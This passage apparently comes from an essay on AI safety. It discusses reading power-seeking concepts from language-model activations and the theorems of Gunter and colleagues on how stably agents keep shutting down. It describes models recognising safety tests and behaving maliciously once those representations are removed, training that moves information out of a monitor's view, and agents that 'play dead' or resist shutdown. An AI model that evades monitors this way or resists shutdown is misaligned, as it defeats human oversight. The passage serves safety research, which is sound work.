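A reading also has to work outside the situations in which researchers found it. Zou and colleagues tested this for happiness by adding to each question a misleading remark from a user who guesses the answer at random. In the smaller LLaMA model, the accuracy of the model's stated ratings fell from 80.3 to 57.7 per cent. Accuracy fell from 79.2 to 67.8 per cent for readings from the last token, and only from 76.5 to 74.6 per cent for readings from the word "happiness" itself. This is encouraging, because misleading remarks may distort an agent's internal state less than its answers. But the test didn't cover power, and the remarks were random, whereas a capable agent could choose the most misleading ones.

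Gurnee and colleagues found that in some safety tests the lens surfaced "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before. A low reading for power in a test might likewise depend on the model recognising that nothing real is at stake.

Further training also changes what can be read from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that after a raw language model was trained to be an assistant, the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared while it was still reading the user's message. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its activations. Removing these representations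 largely reversed the improvement.

Designers might use this method to make the agent's concept of power easier to read. They could train the warehouse agent to say, if interrupted, how much power its current plan would give it. The concept might then be active whenever the agent planned, which would help with powers it doesn't usually think about. But someone would have to label the training answers correctly, and the agent could again learn to say what the labellers would believe.

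### Optimising against the reading

A reading has to be more reliable to work in a penalty than to pass any of these tests. Suppose a reader misses 5 per cent of dangerous plans, and the warehouse agent considers 100 dangerous plans. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because similar plans tend to produce similar readings. But as with a list of forbidden plans, one miss is enough for the agent to pick a dangerous plan if that plan is worth more than ordinary work. A reader's accuracy on a random sample of plans is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plan the agent picks.

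If the agent is trained on the penalty, gradient descent can lower the power reading by making the agent seek less power, or by moving the same information to a direction that the reader doesn't measure. A space with thousands of dimensions has many such directions, and the happiness experiment, where removing an influential direction reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, suggests that some may already carry the information. In the steering experiments, Zou and colleagues measured what the models did in the games, but didn't test whether a power reading stays accurate in a model trained to keep it low. They write that models' understanding of human values still has to become robust to attempts to exploit it.

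Designers could monitor many directions and use the readings only to raise an alarm, not as a penalty or training signal. The agent would then have less opportunity to learn which representations go undetected. This may be the best use of such readings for now, but it doesn't exclude power from the agent's goals. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists worse performance, longer computing times and problems with steerability among the risks of editing a model's representations.

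### How far can the environment change?

Designers may also ask how different an agent's new surroundings can be before it stops behaving well. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, answer this for shutdown. They model an environment as a Markov decision process and label some of its states, such as being switched off, "safe". The agent can't leave a safe state. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of the optimal value reaches a safe state in N steps or fewer on average, from any starting state.

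To compare two environments, they first define a distance between a state s₁ in one and a state s₂ in the other:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { c_R |R₁(s₁, a) − R₂(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P₁(s₁, a), P₂(s₂, a)) }

The first part compares the rewards for taking action a in each state. The second compares the probability distributions over the states that might follow. W is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the distance between the two states. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. The distance between the environments is the largest gap between any state and its closest match in the other environment.

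This distance avoids the problem that POWER had with finer models. If a finer model splits "switched off" into three parking bays with the same rewards and the same future, each bay is at distance 0 from the old state, so the split makes no difference. But both environments must have the same actions, so the distance, like de Blanc's map, can't compare the warehouse before and after the agent gains a new "send command" action.

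Gunter and colleagues prove that for any (N, ε)-safe environment, there is some δ below 1 for which every environment within δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided its safe states are more than √δ away from all its other states. If δ is 0.0001, for example, the safe states must be more than 0.01 away from all the others. The upper limit on the average number of steps before shutdown rises by one, for example from 10 to 11.

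The condition on safe states rules out "playing dead". Suppose an update replaces the warehouse agent's off state with a standby mode, in which it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of waking itself at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and c_T = γ, the distance between standby and off is at most about 0.001. The two environments are nearly the same, but in the new one the agent never shuts down for good. Gunter and colleagues prove that such cases exist however small the change is.

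More fundamentally, the warehouse in the earlier examples isn't (N, ε)-safe for any N, because an agent that starts with its switch permanently disabled never reaches a safe state if it prefers to keep delivering parcels. This is true even at γ = 0.5, when the agent wouldn't choose to disable the switch. The theorem suits tasks that give the agent a reason to stop, whatever state it starts in. Gunter and colleagues add that an agent may resist shutdown for a while before it stops, and that the permitted change may be too small to be useful.

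Their other theorem is about a fixed language model, and it describes situations partly in the model's own terms. Each state includes the model's activations at some layer, together with facts about the world that the model can't see. The distance between two environments depends on how far the activations move, how sharply the model's choices respond to such movements, and how much the effects of its actions change. For a small enough distance, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than that distance times

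B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × |S_safe|

where |S_safe| is the number of safe states and λ is, roughly, the chance that the agent keeps running for another step.

With one safe state and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, λ is 0.9 and B is 10 × 11 = 110, so a distance of 0.001 lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 0.11. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent, B is 10,100 and the same distance gives no useful limit. The distance also grows quickly with the size of the model's world. With 1,000 states, and choices that respond to movements at a rate of at most 1, moving each state's activations by 0.001 gives a distance of ½ × 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 500.

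The theorem assumes that the model's policy stays the same, so it doesn't cover further training. People also have to specify which states in the new environment count as safe, so the agent's representations don't provide the definition of shutdown. Gunter and colleagues expect the guarantee to weaken as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real work, so its activations in the two settings will be further apart. Designers can at least measure that distance before they rely on the test.
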